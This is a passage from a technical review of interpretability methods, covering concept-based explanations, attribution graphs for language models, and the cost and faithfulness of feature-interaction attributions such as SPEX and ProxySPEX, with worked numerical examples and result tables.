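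Checking strict sufficiency means trying every combination of the remaining concepts, and 150 concepts have about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They then need only one run, with everything outside the set erased. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it does not hold in general. For the earlier phrase "not very good", this shortcut would make "good" alone appear sufficient, although only "very" and "good" together guarantee a positive output.

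For satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 network mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. But a few explanations usually cover a whole group of images. In the four groups that the paper examines most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. This is partly because images with thousands of explanations are likely to have some in common. Better evidence of a shared pattern is that when the researchers split a group at random, the most frequent explanations in the two halves mostly matched.

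Some of the common explanations are odd. When CLIP itself was the classifier, {fairy} and {coal} were each among the five most widely applicable explanations for pictures of annual crops, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} was among those for ships. Canizales and colleagues interpret these as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. It's also possible that the word list contains no good name for what the model uses, and that "fairy" happens to have a similar direction.

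### Attribution graphs for language models

Attribution graphs combine both families. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed them in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how a language model arrives at its next token. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks that uses a large dictionary of learned concepts, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their actual values and add correction terms for the replacement's errors. Each concept's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier concepts, the words of the prompt and the correction terms. A backward pass computes these contributions, which become the links of the graph.

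The links are propagation scores for the replacement model, so the researchers test them by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path from "Dallas" through concepts for Texas to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas concepts and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the original model responded to a specific change as the graph predicted.

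Attribution graphs capture only part of what a model does. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Like the LRP rules that treat attention weights as constants, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

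*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus on December 3, 2026, from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This makes it less likely that graphs of this kind will soon account for most of a large model's behaviour, but it doesn't undermine a particular path that has passed an intervention test, like the one through Texas.

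### How FaCT and ConEx measure faithfulness

In CRAFT, the model never uses the concepts to make its prediction, so their importance has to be estimated afterwards. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the model so that it has to use them. They insert a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at a hidden layer as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The upper layers see only this rewritten version. These layers are of a special type, called B-cos, that has no bias terms and acts on any one input like multiplication by a matrix. The output for a class is therefore an exact sum:

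output = Σ over concepts k of (weight of k for this input × activation of k)

For a photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the output. The same arithmetic traces each concept back to the pixels. Forcing all information through the dictionary lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

An exact sum alone does not show what would happen without a concept, or whether two concepts work only in combination. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore removed concepts from 400 images in order of importance. When they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions, both the output for the predicted class and the overall accuracy fell faster than with gradient scores or Sobol indices. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sobol indices because they were estimated from only 4 sample designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32 for a handful of concepts. With FaCT's large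 dictionary, even 4 designs required more than 32,000 runs per image.

At early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that are active in every image. They may represent average activations that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers protected them from deletion, so its advantage doesn't depend on these concepts.

FaCT's other main metric measures how consistent its concepts are. The score is the average similarity between image regions that activate a concept, as measured by an independent vision model, minus the average similarity between randomly chosen regions. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary channels of the same type of network. Participants in a user study also found the concepts easier to interpret. These results don't establish faithfulness, because a concept can be consistent and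 easy to name but contribute nothing to a prediction.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, leave the model unchanged and combine propagation with perturbation. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in the images. ConEx represents each attribute by a direction, the average activation of segments that show it minus the average of segments that show other attributes. For a new image, it marks where the activations match this direction and multiplies the result by LRP relevance, so that a region needs both to score highly. It then masks the region where it found the concept and weights the concept's map by the relative drop in probability:

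weight of concept k = [p(image) − p(image with k masked)] / p(image)

The main evaluation of ConEx ranks concepts, as CRAFT's deletion test does, but reveals or hides them in the image itself. Elisha and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the area under the curve of the model's output. They compared ConEx with ACE, which clusters the activations of image segments; ICE, which factorises activations; and MCD. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) reports that MCD divides the activations into multi-dimensional subspaces so that the concepts account for more of the model's decisions.

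| Model and test | ACE | ICE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, revealing concepts (higher is better) | 44.89 | 43.74 | 48.16 | 51.20 |
| ResNet50, hiding concepts (lower is better) | 10.82 | 11.28 | 9.56 | 8.74 |
| ViT-B, revealing concepts (higher is better) | 30.97 | 30.18 | 33.23 | 35.33 |
| ViT-B, hiding concepts (lower is better) | 13.15 | 13.70 | 11.93 | 10.35 |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, for which ConEx provides concept directions but not yet the maps for individual images.

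ConEx also did slightly better than ordinary heatmaps when the test revealed or hid pixels. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.11 for revealing pixels and 8.49 for hiding them (lower is better), while the best heatmap method scored 58.03 and 9.53. ConEx has an advantage here because it weights its maps by the effect of masking, which is close to what the test measures. Because these tests also create unnatural images, the researchers added FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. ConEx scored 0.64 for highlighting only the important parts and 0.78 for including all of them, compared with 0.61 and 0.76 for the best heatmap. On this test it used the bird parts that FunnyBirds defines, so the result doesn't measure how well it finds concepts on its own.

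The results for FaCT and ConEx are not comparable because FaCT deletes entries of its own dictionary inside a modified network, while ConEx hides regions of the image from an ordinary network. Both papers support the claim that their top-ranked concepts affect the output more than those chosen by the alternatives.

### Concepts depend on how researchers look for them

A method can report only concepts that are in its dictionary. ConEx uses only attributes that a language model associates with the class, and those for the class "safe" are unlikely to include a watermark. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. But if the classifier relies on the watermark, an explanation that omits it is wrong.

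Dictionaries learned from data depend on the images and settings used. CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied it to a basketball photograph, it produced a "floor" concept for basketball and a similar one for volleyball, with no connection between them. FaCT's shared dictionary showed that balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, which helps explain why the model confused them. But FaCT dictionaries of equal size still differed when trained with different limits on the number of active concepts, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical.

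People usually name the concepts. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their subjective understanding of the example images. Automatic naming tools can produce different labels from the ones people choose. For a FaCT concept that the researchers called "limbs", the best of a tool's three suggestions was "flexible". The concept has the same effect on the output under either name, but a reader would draw different conclusions about what the model had recognised.

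Finally, the concepts may leave out something the prediction depends on. Canizales and colleagues observed this with SPLiCE, an erasure method that first rewrites the activations as a combination of a few named concepts. For VGG networks, the rewriting often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they dropped the method for those models. CRAFT's factorisation is also only approximate, and the difference between A and UWᵀ isn't assigned to any concept. FaCT's predictions have no such remainder, but only because the modified network can't use anything outside the dictionary, so its explanations are exact for that network but not for the original.

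## What does it cost to compute interactions?

The computation needed for an interaction explanation depends on how many scores a method must produce and how many times it must run the model. Both numbers grow quickly. An input with 20 features has 1,048,576 possible masks. A model that compares an image with a caption may receive 226 image and text tokens, which form 25,425 pairs. With 100 features, there are about 75 million sets of five.

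The number of runs can be very different from the number of scores. PredDiff's joint effect compares outputs for inputs with at most two groups missing. For all pairs of 226 tokens, this takes one run with everything present, 226 with one token missing and 25,425 with two missing, or 25,652 runs in total. The Shapley interaction index averages over all contexts. With 20 features, one pair has 262,144 contexts, and each context requires four outputs, so a single exact score takes all 1,048,576 runs. The other 189 pairs need no more runs because they use the same outputs. At 100 runs per second, the exact computation would take about three hours for 20 features and about four months for 30.

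Faster arithmetic reduces only the work done after the model runs. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes exact Faith-Shap scores from a complete table of masked outputs. Existing software built a matrix with one row and one column per mask, which for 20 features would have about 10¹² entries. TT-FSI instead goes through the features one at a time and tracks only the sizes of two sets, because the formula's weights depend only on those sizes. It takes under 10 seconds for 20 features, not counting the model runs needed to produce all 1,048,576 outputs. The method is practical for small tabular models and for checking faster estimators, but not for a large language model.

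### Estimating from a sample of masks

Sampling estimators run the model on some of the masks and calculate every score from that sample. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes existing estimators as either slow or inaccurate. SHAP-IQ reuses each output for all scores, which is fast but noisy. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a surrogate with a term for every group, which is more accurate but requires many more runs.

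Both methods have to list every group up to the chosen size. For 100 features and groups of up to five, the list has about 79 million entries. A regression that favours zero coefficients can work with fewer model runs than terms, but it still has to store and search the whole list. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 features. The limit is higher for pairs alone, since a list of 25,425 pairs is manageable.

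Sampling can be slow for pairs too if the method treats each pair separately. Janizek and colleagues estimated Shapley interactions for a small network with 500 features, using only 200 samples. They projected that explaining 1,000 inputs would take 1,000 hours.

### SPEX: recovering a few large terms

SPEX avoids listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter and that those are small. It describes the masked outputs by Fourier terms instead of dividends. The Fourier term F(S) of a set S is added to the output if an even number of the features in S are present, and subtracted if an odd number are:

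f(mask) = Σ (−1)^(number of features of S that are present) × F(S), summed over all sets S

An invented model has four features, A to D, and only two nonzero terms, 3 for the pair AB and −2 for D. With everything masked, both terms count as even, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. If the nonzero terms aren't known in advance, a method would have to consider all 16 sets of features.

SPEX first ties features together to reduce the number of masks. If A is tied to C and B to D, only four masks are left:

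| Features present | none | A, C | B, D | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | −5 | −1 | 5 |

These four outputs give the totals of four groups of terms, called buckets, but not the 16 individual terms. For example, (1 + 5 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3 is the total for AB, AD, BC and CD, the sets with one feature from each tied pair, and (1 − 5 + 1 − 5)/4 = −2 is the total for B, D, ABC and ACD. The other two buckets are zero. Merging terms this way is called aliasing. It does little harm if most terms are close to zero, because a bucket then usually contains at most one large term.

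To identify that term, SPEX repeats the masks with some features flipped, so that present features become absent and absent ones present. Kang and colleagues call this a shift. Flipping A changes the sign of every term whose set contains A and leaves the others unchanged.

| Terms in the bucket | Total | Total with A flipped | Total with B flipped | Term found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AD, BC, CD | 3 | −3 | −3 | AB |
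| B, D, ABC, ACD | −2 | −2 | −2 | D |

The first total changes sign both times, so its set contains A and B. The second never changes sign, so its set contains neither A nor B, which leaves only D. This took 12 runs instead of 16. The reduction is small for four features but enormous for 100, which have about 10³⁰ masks.

Flipping one feature at a time would still take up to 100 repeats for 100 features. SPEX flips many at once, and each repeat shows whether the set contains an odd or even number of the flipped features. A BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, determines which features to flip, so that a few dozen repeats identify any small set. The code also corrects wrong signs, which can occur because the other terms in a bucket are rarely exactly zero. The basic decoder finds the right set if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is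 at most t. Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so the decoder can find a set of three features even when two signs are wrong.

Two large terms can fall in the same bucket. If CD had a term of 1, the first bucket would total 4, and flipping A would change it to −3 + 1 = −2. The change in size from 4 to 2 shows that the bucket contains more than one term. SPEX therefore uses three different random groupings, because terms that share a bucket in one grouping are usually in different buckets in another. Once SPEX has found a term, it subtracts that term from every bucket that contains it, which may leave a single term in some of them.

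The number of runs is approximately

C × 2ᵇ × t × log n

where n is the number of features, C = 3 is the number of groupings and 2ᵇ = 256 is the number of masks in each. That is roughly 20,000 runs for 100 features, and 1,000 features need only about one and a half times as many. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can take place in parallel.

Dividends would be a more direct target than Fourier terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes that a sparse Möbius transform can find K important dividends among n features with computation that grows as nK log n. But Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm they had proposed for this fails in practice because dividends amplify small errors in the outputs. Small errors stay small in Fourier terms, and dividends can still be calculated from the finished surrogate.

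### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the outputs

For a large language model, 20,000 runs per explanation is still a lot. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves an equally good fit with about a tenth as many by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large Fourier term, so do its smaller subsets.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree grows by adding one feature at a time, so it finds an interacting pair most easily when one of the two features has an effect on its own. The method then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in two of the tasks.

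To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its surrogate fitted well. For each set among the largest terms, they measured what share of its subsets with one feature fewer were also among the largest. The average was above 80%.

Part of this result comes from the Fourier representation itself. If a model outputs 8 when "not" and "good" are both present and 0 otherwise, its only nonzero dividend is 8, for the pair. Its Fourier terms are 2 for the empty set, −2 for each word and 2 for the pair, so the hierarchy is perfect even though neither word changes the output alone. The finding supports the use of trees, but it doesn't show that words in an interaction usually have effects of their own.

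With a tenth as many runs, the method was about 3 times faster for the small DistilBERT model and about 5 times faster for a larger CLIP model. The speed-up was less than tenfold because fitting the trees also takes time. Reducing the number of runs matters most when each run takes a great deal of compute. In one application, the features were training images, and each run meant training a new image classifier without some of them.

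### Newer surrogates

Converting trees into Fourier terms is slow when the trees are deep. One tree of depth 10 can produce up to 4¹⁰ terms, about a million. ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, skips this conversion and calculates the interaction scores directly from the leaves.

Every leaf of a tree is a rule about which features are present and which are absent. If a leaf adds 3 when "good" is present and "not" is absent, its dividends are 3 for "good" and −3 for the pair. The formula for the Shapley and Banzhaf interactions uses only how many features the rule requires to be present or absent and how many of them are in the group. A leaf at depth 10 affects at most 45 pairs, and the time per score grows with the size of the tree rather than exponentially with its depth. The same calculation gives exact scores for a model that is itself made of trees.

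The trees' predictions may also differ from the model's outputs. To correct for this, ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in the difference by sampling and add them to the scores. The result would be exact with all masks available, but with fewer, the correction can make the scores less accurate. For Shapley interactions among groups of k ≥ 2 of n features, the variance of the sampling step can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. For triples among 100 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000, so a few thousand runs would be too few. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. They applied ProxySHAP to inputs with thousands of features, and one explanation of an image–text model took 2,048 runs.

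*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a different surrogate, a tensor network, which stores the coefficients of all possible products of features in a chain or tree of small tables. The network is linear in each feature, so it can also be evaluated with a feature partly present.

In the earlier "not very good" example, the interaction between "not" and "good" is −4 without "very" and −2.5 with it. If "very" is present to a degree t between 0 and 1, a tensor network surrogate gives −4 + 1.5t. Two values of t determine this line, and its average, −3.25, is the Shapley interaction. With n features, the line becomes a curve, which n − 1 values of t determine for a pair. A group of k features needs 2ᵏ(n − k + 1) passes through the surrogate, which is 196 for a pair among 50 features. This shortcut doesn't work for an ordinary network,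 because its output for a half-present word need not be halfway between its outputs with and without the word.

The method, called TN-SHAP, was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy on tabular data. Its scores are exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate's errors can distort the scores more for larger groups of features. If the surrogate is off by at most ε on every mask, the score can be off by up to 4ε for a pair and 32ε for a group of five.

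### When the structure of the model helps

Some models allow exact scores without trying every mask. In a graph network with T layers, a node's final value depends only on nodes at most T steps away. If the output is the sum of the final values, nodes that don't influence the same final value can't interact. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms and each final value depends on at most 8 of them. Then 30 × 2⁸ = 7,680 partial calculations replace more than a billion masks. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses exact calculation for such networks.

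How much the structure helps can depend on how the model is represented. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) proves that exact Shapley-Taylor scores can be computed quickly in parallel if the table of masked outputs is available as a tensor train, a chain-shaped tensor network. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no fast general method is known. For an ordinary neural network, someone would first have to find a compact tensor train that reproduces its outputs, and one may not exist.

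### What the shortcuts miss

Parity functions show how much the assumptions of SPEX and ProxySPEX differ. Suppose a model with 100 features outputs 1 if an odd number of A, B and C are present, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, it has a single Fourier term, −1/2 for the set ABC. This makes it easy for SPEX, but the function isn't hierarchical, since no single feature or pair has a term. Half of the masks give 1 whether or not A is present, so splitting on A first doesn't help a decision tree. The tree has to split on two of the three features by chance before splitting on the third becomes useful. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse on functions that are sparse but not hierarchical.

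A parity of ten features also has only one Fourier term besides the constant, but that term involves all ten features, which is too many for the basic decoder with t = 5. A majority vote among 101 features is not sparse. It has Fourier terms for sets of every odd size, including 166,650 sets of three, far too many for 256 buckets. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

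Random masks also make interactions among large groups of features hard to detect. They leave out each feature half the time, so all ten words of a particular phrase are present in only about one of 1,024 masks. That is about 20 masks in 20,000 runs, or about two in 2,000. An interaction that needs all ten words would hardly affect the fit, even if it determines the model's answer on the complete text.

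Users can detect many of these failures by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on masks that were not used for fitting. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 such masks per input. A poor match shows that the surrogate is missing something, but not which features are involved. A good average match does not rule out the ten-word case, because the test masks rarely contain all ten words either.

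### Summing walks in one backward pass

Propagation methods do not need masks, but the number of walks can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A graph with M nodes and a network with L layers can have up to M^(L+1) walks, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 nodes and four layers.

To score a set of nodes, GNN-LRP adds up the relevance of the walks that stay inside it. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) presents sGNN-LRP, which gets the same sum without calculating the individual walks. It uses the rule that ab + ac = a(b + c). Walks that meet at the same neuron continue in the same way, so the algorithm can add their relevance there and pass on only the total. This is a form of message passing, a technique from probability theory. At every layer, the algorithm drops any relevance that has reached nodes outside the set.

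Add a third node, C, with input 3 to the earlier two-layer network in which A has input 1 and B has input 2. Every connection again has strength 1, so all three nodes hold 6 after the first layer and 18 after the second, and the output is 54. The score of the set {A, B} takes three steps:

1. At the top, keep the 18 at A and the 18 at B, and drop the 18 at C.
2. Each of the two passes 6 to every middle node. A and B then have 12 each, and the 12 at C is dropped.
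3. Each 12 divides among the inputs in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, giving 2 to A, 4 to B and 6 to C. Keep the amounts for A and B, which add up to 6 + 6 = 12.

Eight walks stay inside {A, B}. The four that start at A have a relevance of 1 each and the four that start at B have a relevance of 2 each, so their sum is also 12.

For a set of |S| nodes, the computation grows as L|S|² instead of |S|ᴸ. Xiong and colleagues measured the time to score sets of five nodes:

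| Data and depth of the network | Adding up the walks | sGNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, 3 layers | 0.224 s | 0.004 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 5 layers | 6.07 s | 0.006 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| Sentences, 3 layers | 316 s | 0.030 s |
| Reddit graphs, 5 layers | failed | 0.195 s |

With seven layers, the single pass was more than 14,000 times faster than adding up the walks. On the Reddit graphs, adding up the walks either ran out of memory or took longer than six minutes.

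The sum leaves out every walk that steps outside the set. Xiong and colleagues therefore also define a score that includes these walks but multiplies their relevance by a factor α, between 0 and 1, for each step outside. Computing this score takes two passes. With α = 1, the score is the relevance of all walks that touch the set, which is the propagation counterpart of the effect of removing the set.

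Isolating an interaction takes more than one pass. The 12 for {A, B} includes the walks that stay at A and those that stay at B, so it takes three passes to find the interaction, which is 9, as in the two-node network. For a set of k nodes, the dividend formula needs up to 2ᵏ − 1 passes, one for each nonempty subset. Ten nodes need up to 1,023 passes, which would take about 10 seconds at the speed measured for seven layers. The Symbolic XAI search also needs one pass for every subset in its table.

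The computation therefore grows exponentially with the size of the group instead of the depth of the network. This is an improvement because a network's depth is fixed, while people rarely want to read interactions among more than a few features. A shallow network also limits the computation, since any set with more nodes than a walk can visit has an entry of zero.

### Searching for the most relevant walks

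Sometimes the user has no particular set in mind and wants to see the strongest walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds them with max-product message passing, which replaces the sum at each neuron with a maximum. If two partial walks reach the same neuron, any extension multiplies both by the same factors, so the weaker one can never become part of the best walk. The algorithm therefore keeps only the strongest partial walk at each neuron before moving to the next layer.

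This reasoning requires non-negative factors, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a partial walk with negative relevance can become positive when extended. The exact version of the search therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and continues until it has found enough positive ones. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first depart from the best one, and searches each group.

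The exact version finds walks from neuron to neuron, but users usually want walks from node to node. The relevance of a node walk is a sum over many neuron walks, so the strongest neuron walk may not belong to the strongest node walk. For node walks, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation called AMP-ave, which assumes that the neurons within a node pass on relevance in similar proportions.

AMP-ave was tested on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, with a four-layer network that predicted who would be infected. It found the most relevant walk in 0.137 seconds, the top 25 in 1.2 seconds and the top 1,000 in 86 seconds. Checking every walk was estimated to take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. The true chain of infection was among the top five walks about 94% of the time.

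No theorem guarantees the accuracy of AMP-ave. On graphs small enough to check every walk, it was accurate with the γ rule at γ = 0.2 or more but poor at γ = 0, the only value that gives exact Taylor terms. A list of the top walks can also miss an important set of nodes if the set's relevance is spread over many weak walks, so the search complements sGNN-LRP but can't replace it.

### The cost of second derivatives

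Methods based on the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, score pairs without running the model on every pair. One backward pass through the gradient gives one row of the table, which holds the second derivatives for one feature and all the others. The full Hessian for 500 features takes about 500 backward passes, although there are 124,750 pairs. Integrated Hessians repeats this computation at many points between the baseline and the input.

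Janizek and colleagues compared Integrated Hessians with several other methods on inputs with 5, 50 and 500 features. It was slower than existing methods on small inputs but scaled better to large ones, partly because a graphics processor can calculate the rows in parallel. Using a smoother replacement for ReLU also reduces the computation, because the integral needs fewer points. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed grows at most in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the function's sharpness.

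Using the Hessian at the input alone would take much less computation, but it can miss an interaction completely. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on "exclusive or", the parity of two features. The network's output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. Integrated Hessians detects the interaction because the line from the baseline to the input crosses the region where the output changes.

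For images, even one complete Hessian is too large. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairs. *H-Sets* calculates only selected rows of the Hessian. It divides the image into regions, starts from the most important pixel in a region and looks for others that have a large second derivative with it. It adds these to a set and, if the set has fewer than about 2,000 features, continues from the strongest of them.

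*H-Sets* then scores the set with ordinary gradients, using 50 to 100 random subsets and the same number of points along the line from the baseline. The score sums the values of the sampled subsets, so it avoids the 2ᵏ terms of a dividend but also includes effects of smaller groups. With a VGG network on bird photographs, one set took 15.8 seconds, five took 25.0 and nine took 35.6. Because the search uses the Hessian at the input, it can miss interactions where the network's output is locally flat.

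### Costs side by side

The pass counts in this table aren't directly comparable, since a backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass and the methods estimate different quantities. "Largest input" means the largest input with a reported explanation, not a proven limit.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per explanation | Largest input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perturbation** | | | | |
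| TT-FSI | Outputs | All 2ᵈ masks | 20 features | None about the model |
| SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ | Outputs | Chosen by the user; more for larger groups | About 20 features | Users need only small groups |
| SPEX | Outputs | About 20,000 for 100 features | About 1,000 features | Few large Fourier terms, mostly on sets of up to five |
| ProxySPEX | Outputs | About 2,000 for 100 features | Up to 512 words | Hierarchical interactions |
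| ProxySHAP | Outputs | Chosen by the user; 2,048 in one example | Thousands of features | Trees fit the outputs well |
| **Propagation** | | | | |
| sGNN-LRP | Layers and weights | 1 per set; up to 2ᵏ − 1 to isolate an interaction | Reddit graphs | A relevance rule for every layer |
| AMP-ave | Layers and weights | 1 search, extended for each further walk | 1,000 nodes | Neurons in a node pass on relevance similarly |
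| Integrated Hessians | Gradients | About d at each point on the line | 500 features | A smoothed network behaves like the original |
| *H-Sets* | Gradients | Some Hessian rows, then thousands of gradients per set | Photographs, by pixel | Interacting pairs lead to the larger sets |

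## Are interaction explanations more faithful to the model than heatmaps?

Explanations that include interactions usually predict a model's output on masked inputs better than single-feature scores do, if the method can run the model enough times. It is harder to show that they are more faithful in any broader sense. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure it in several non-equivalent ways. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

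### Predicting the output for new masks

One test treats the explanation as a surrogate. The researcher masks the input at random, adds up the scores of the features and groups that remain, and compares the total with the model's output. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (prediction − output)² / Σ (output − average output)²

where both sums run over the test masks. Perfect predictions score 1. Always predicting the average output scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

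For the earlier phrase "not very good", the best surrogate with one number per word has an R² of 0.75 over the eight masks. The Shapley values score 0.74, and Faith-Banzhaf, which adds a number for each pair of words, scores 0.99.

Kang and colleagues used this test to compare SPEX with other methods on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews by sentiment. In the other two, a small Llama 3.2 model answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting, with 100 examples from each. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. All methods had the same number of training masks, from 16,128 to 43,008 depending on input length.

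| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf (largest groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 (four) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 (two) |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (two) |
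| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (four) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 (three) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow |

SPEX did better than the three single-feature methods (LIME, Banzhaf and SHAP) in every row, by 0.04 to 0.49 over the best of them. Faith-Banzhaf, which lists every small group, did better than SPEX on HotpotQA with 16–31 sentences, so listing them all can still be better when the input is short enough.

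Kang and colleagues summarise the gain on long inputs as about 20%. For the longest reviews, this matches the ratio of SPEX's R² to that of LIME or Banzhaf (0.71 / 0.59 = 1.20), an absolute difference of 0.12. The 20% figure does not apply to SHAP, which did far worse.

SHAP's scores are negative because conservation fixes its surrogate's average prediction. If each word has an even chance of staying, that average is halfway between the outputs for the full and the empty text, but the model's average output may differ. Suppose a long review scores 5 when complete and 0 when empty, and half-masked versions average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. SHAP's predictions average 2.5, which is 1.5 too high, so R² can't exceed 1 − 1.5²/0.5² = −8. SHAP is therefore a poor predictor for half-masked text, but that doesn't make it a bad way to divide up the output for the complete text, which is what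 Shapley values are for.

The baseline therefore matters a great deal. Almost any surrogate fitted to random masks would look like a major improvement over SHAP, even if it contained no interactions.

Butler and colleagues accordingly compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, here a linear surrogate with one coefficient per feature, and left SHAP out because of its negative scores. They used four datasets:

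| Dataset | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| DROP | 256–512 words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP-ViT-B/32 |

Across these datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, as measured by R² on 1,000 test masks per input. The number of training masks grew with input length. A 256-word review, for example, had between 4,096 and 16,384. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks rose, while the LASSO stopped improving. SPEX matched the LASSO only when the number of masks was near the top of the range.

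### Why a better fit is partly guaranteed

A surrogate with pairwise terms becomes an additive surrogate when every pair's coefficient is zero. With unlimited masks, its best fit to the test masks therefore can't be worse than the additive surrogate's. Even tiny interactions would give the larger surrogate a higher R².

That guarantee disappears when masks are limited, since extra terms can fit chance patterns in the training sample. A 256-word review has 32,640 pairs, which is more than the number of training masks. A comparison is informative if both methods get the same training masks and the test masks are new. The shortest inputs in Kang and colleagues' study don't meet the second condition, because an input with 11 features has only 2,048 possible masks, so most of the random test masks will also have been training masks.

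The results for long inputs are more convincing. For reviews of 256–511 words, SPEX used about 100 nonzero terms on average, which is fewer than the number of words, so its advantage over a heatmap did not come from using more numbers. SPEX was less faithful than the LASSO when masks were scarce, which shows that adding interactions can also make an explanation less faithful.

The size of the gap also measures how far the model is from additive. On HotpotQA with 8–15 sentences, single-feature scores accounted for 38% of the variation in the output and SPEX for 87%. The model's answer must therefore depend heavily on combinations of sentences, as expected for questions that require several facts.

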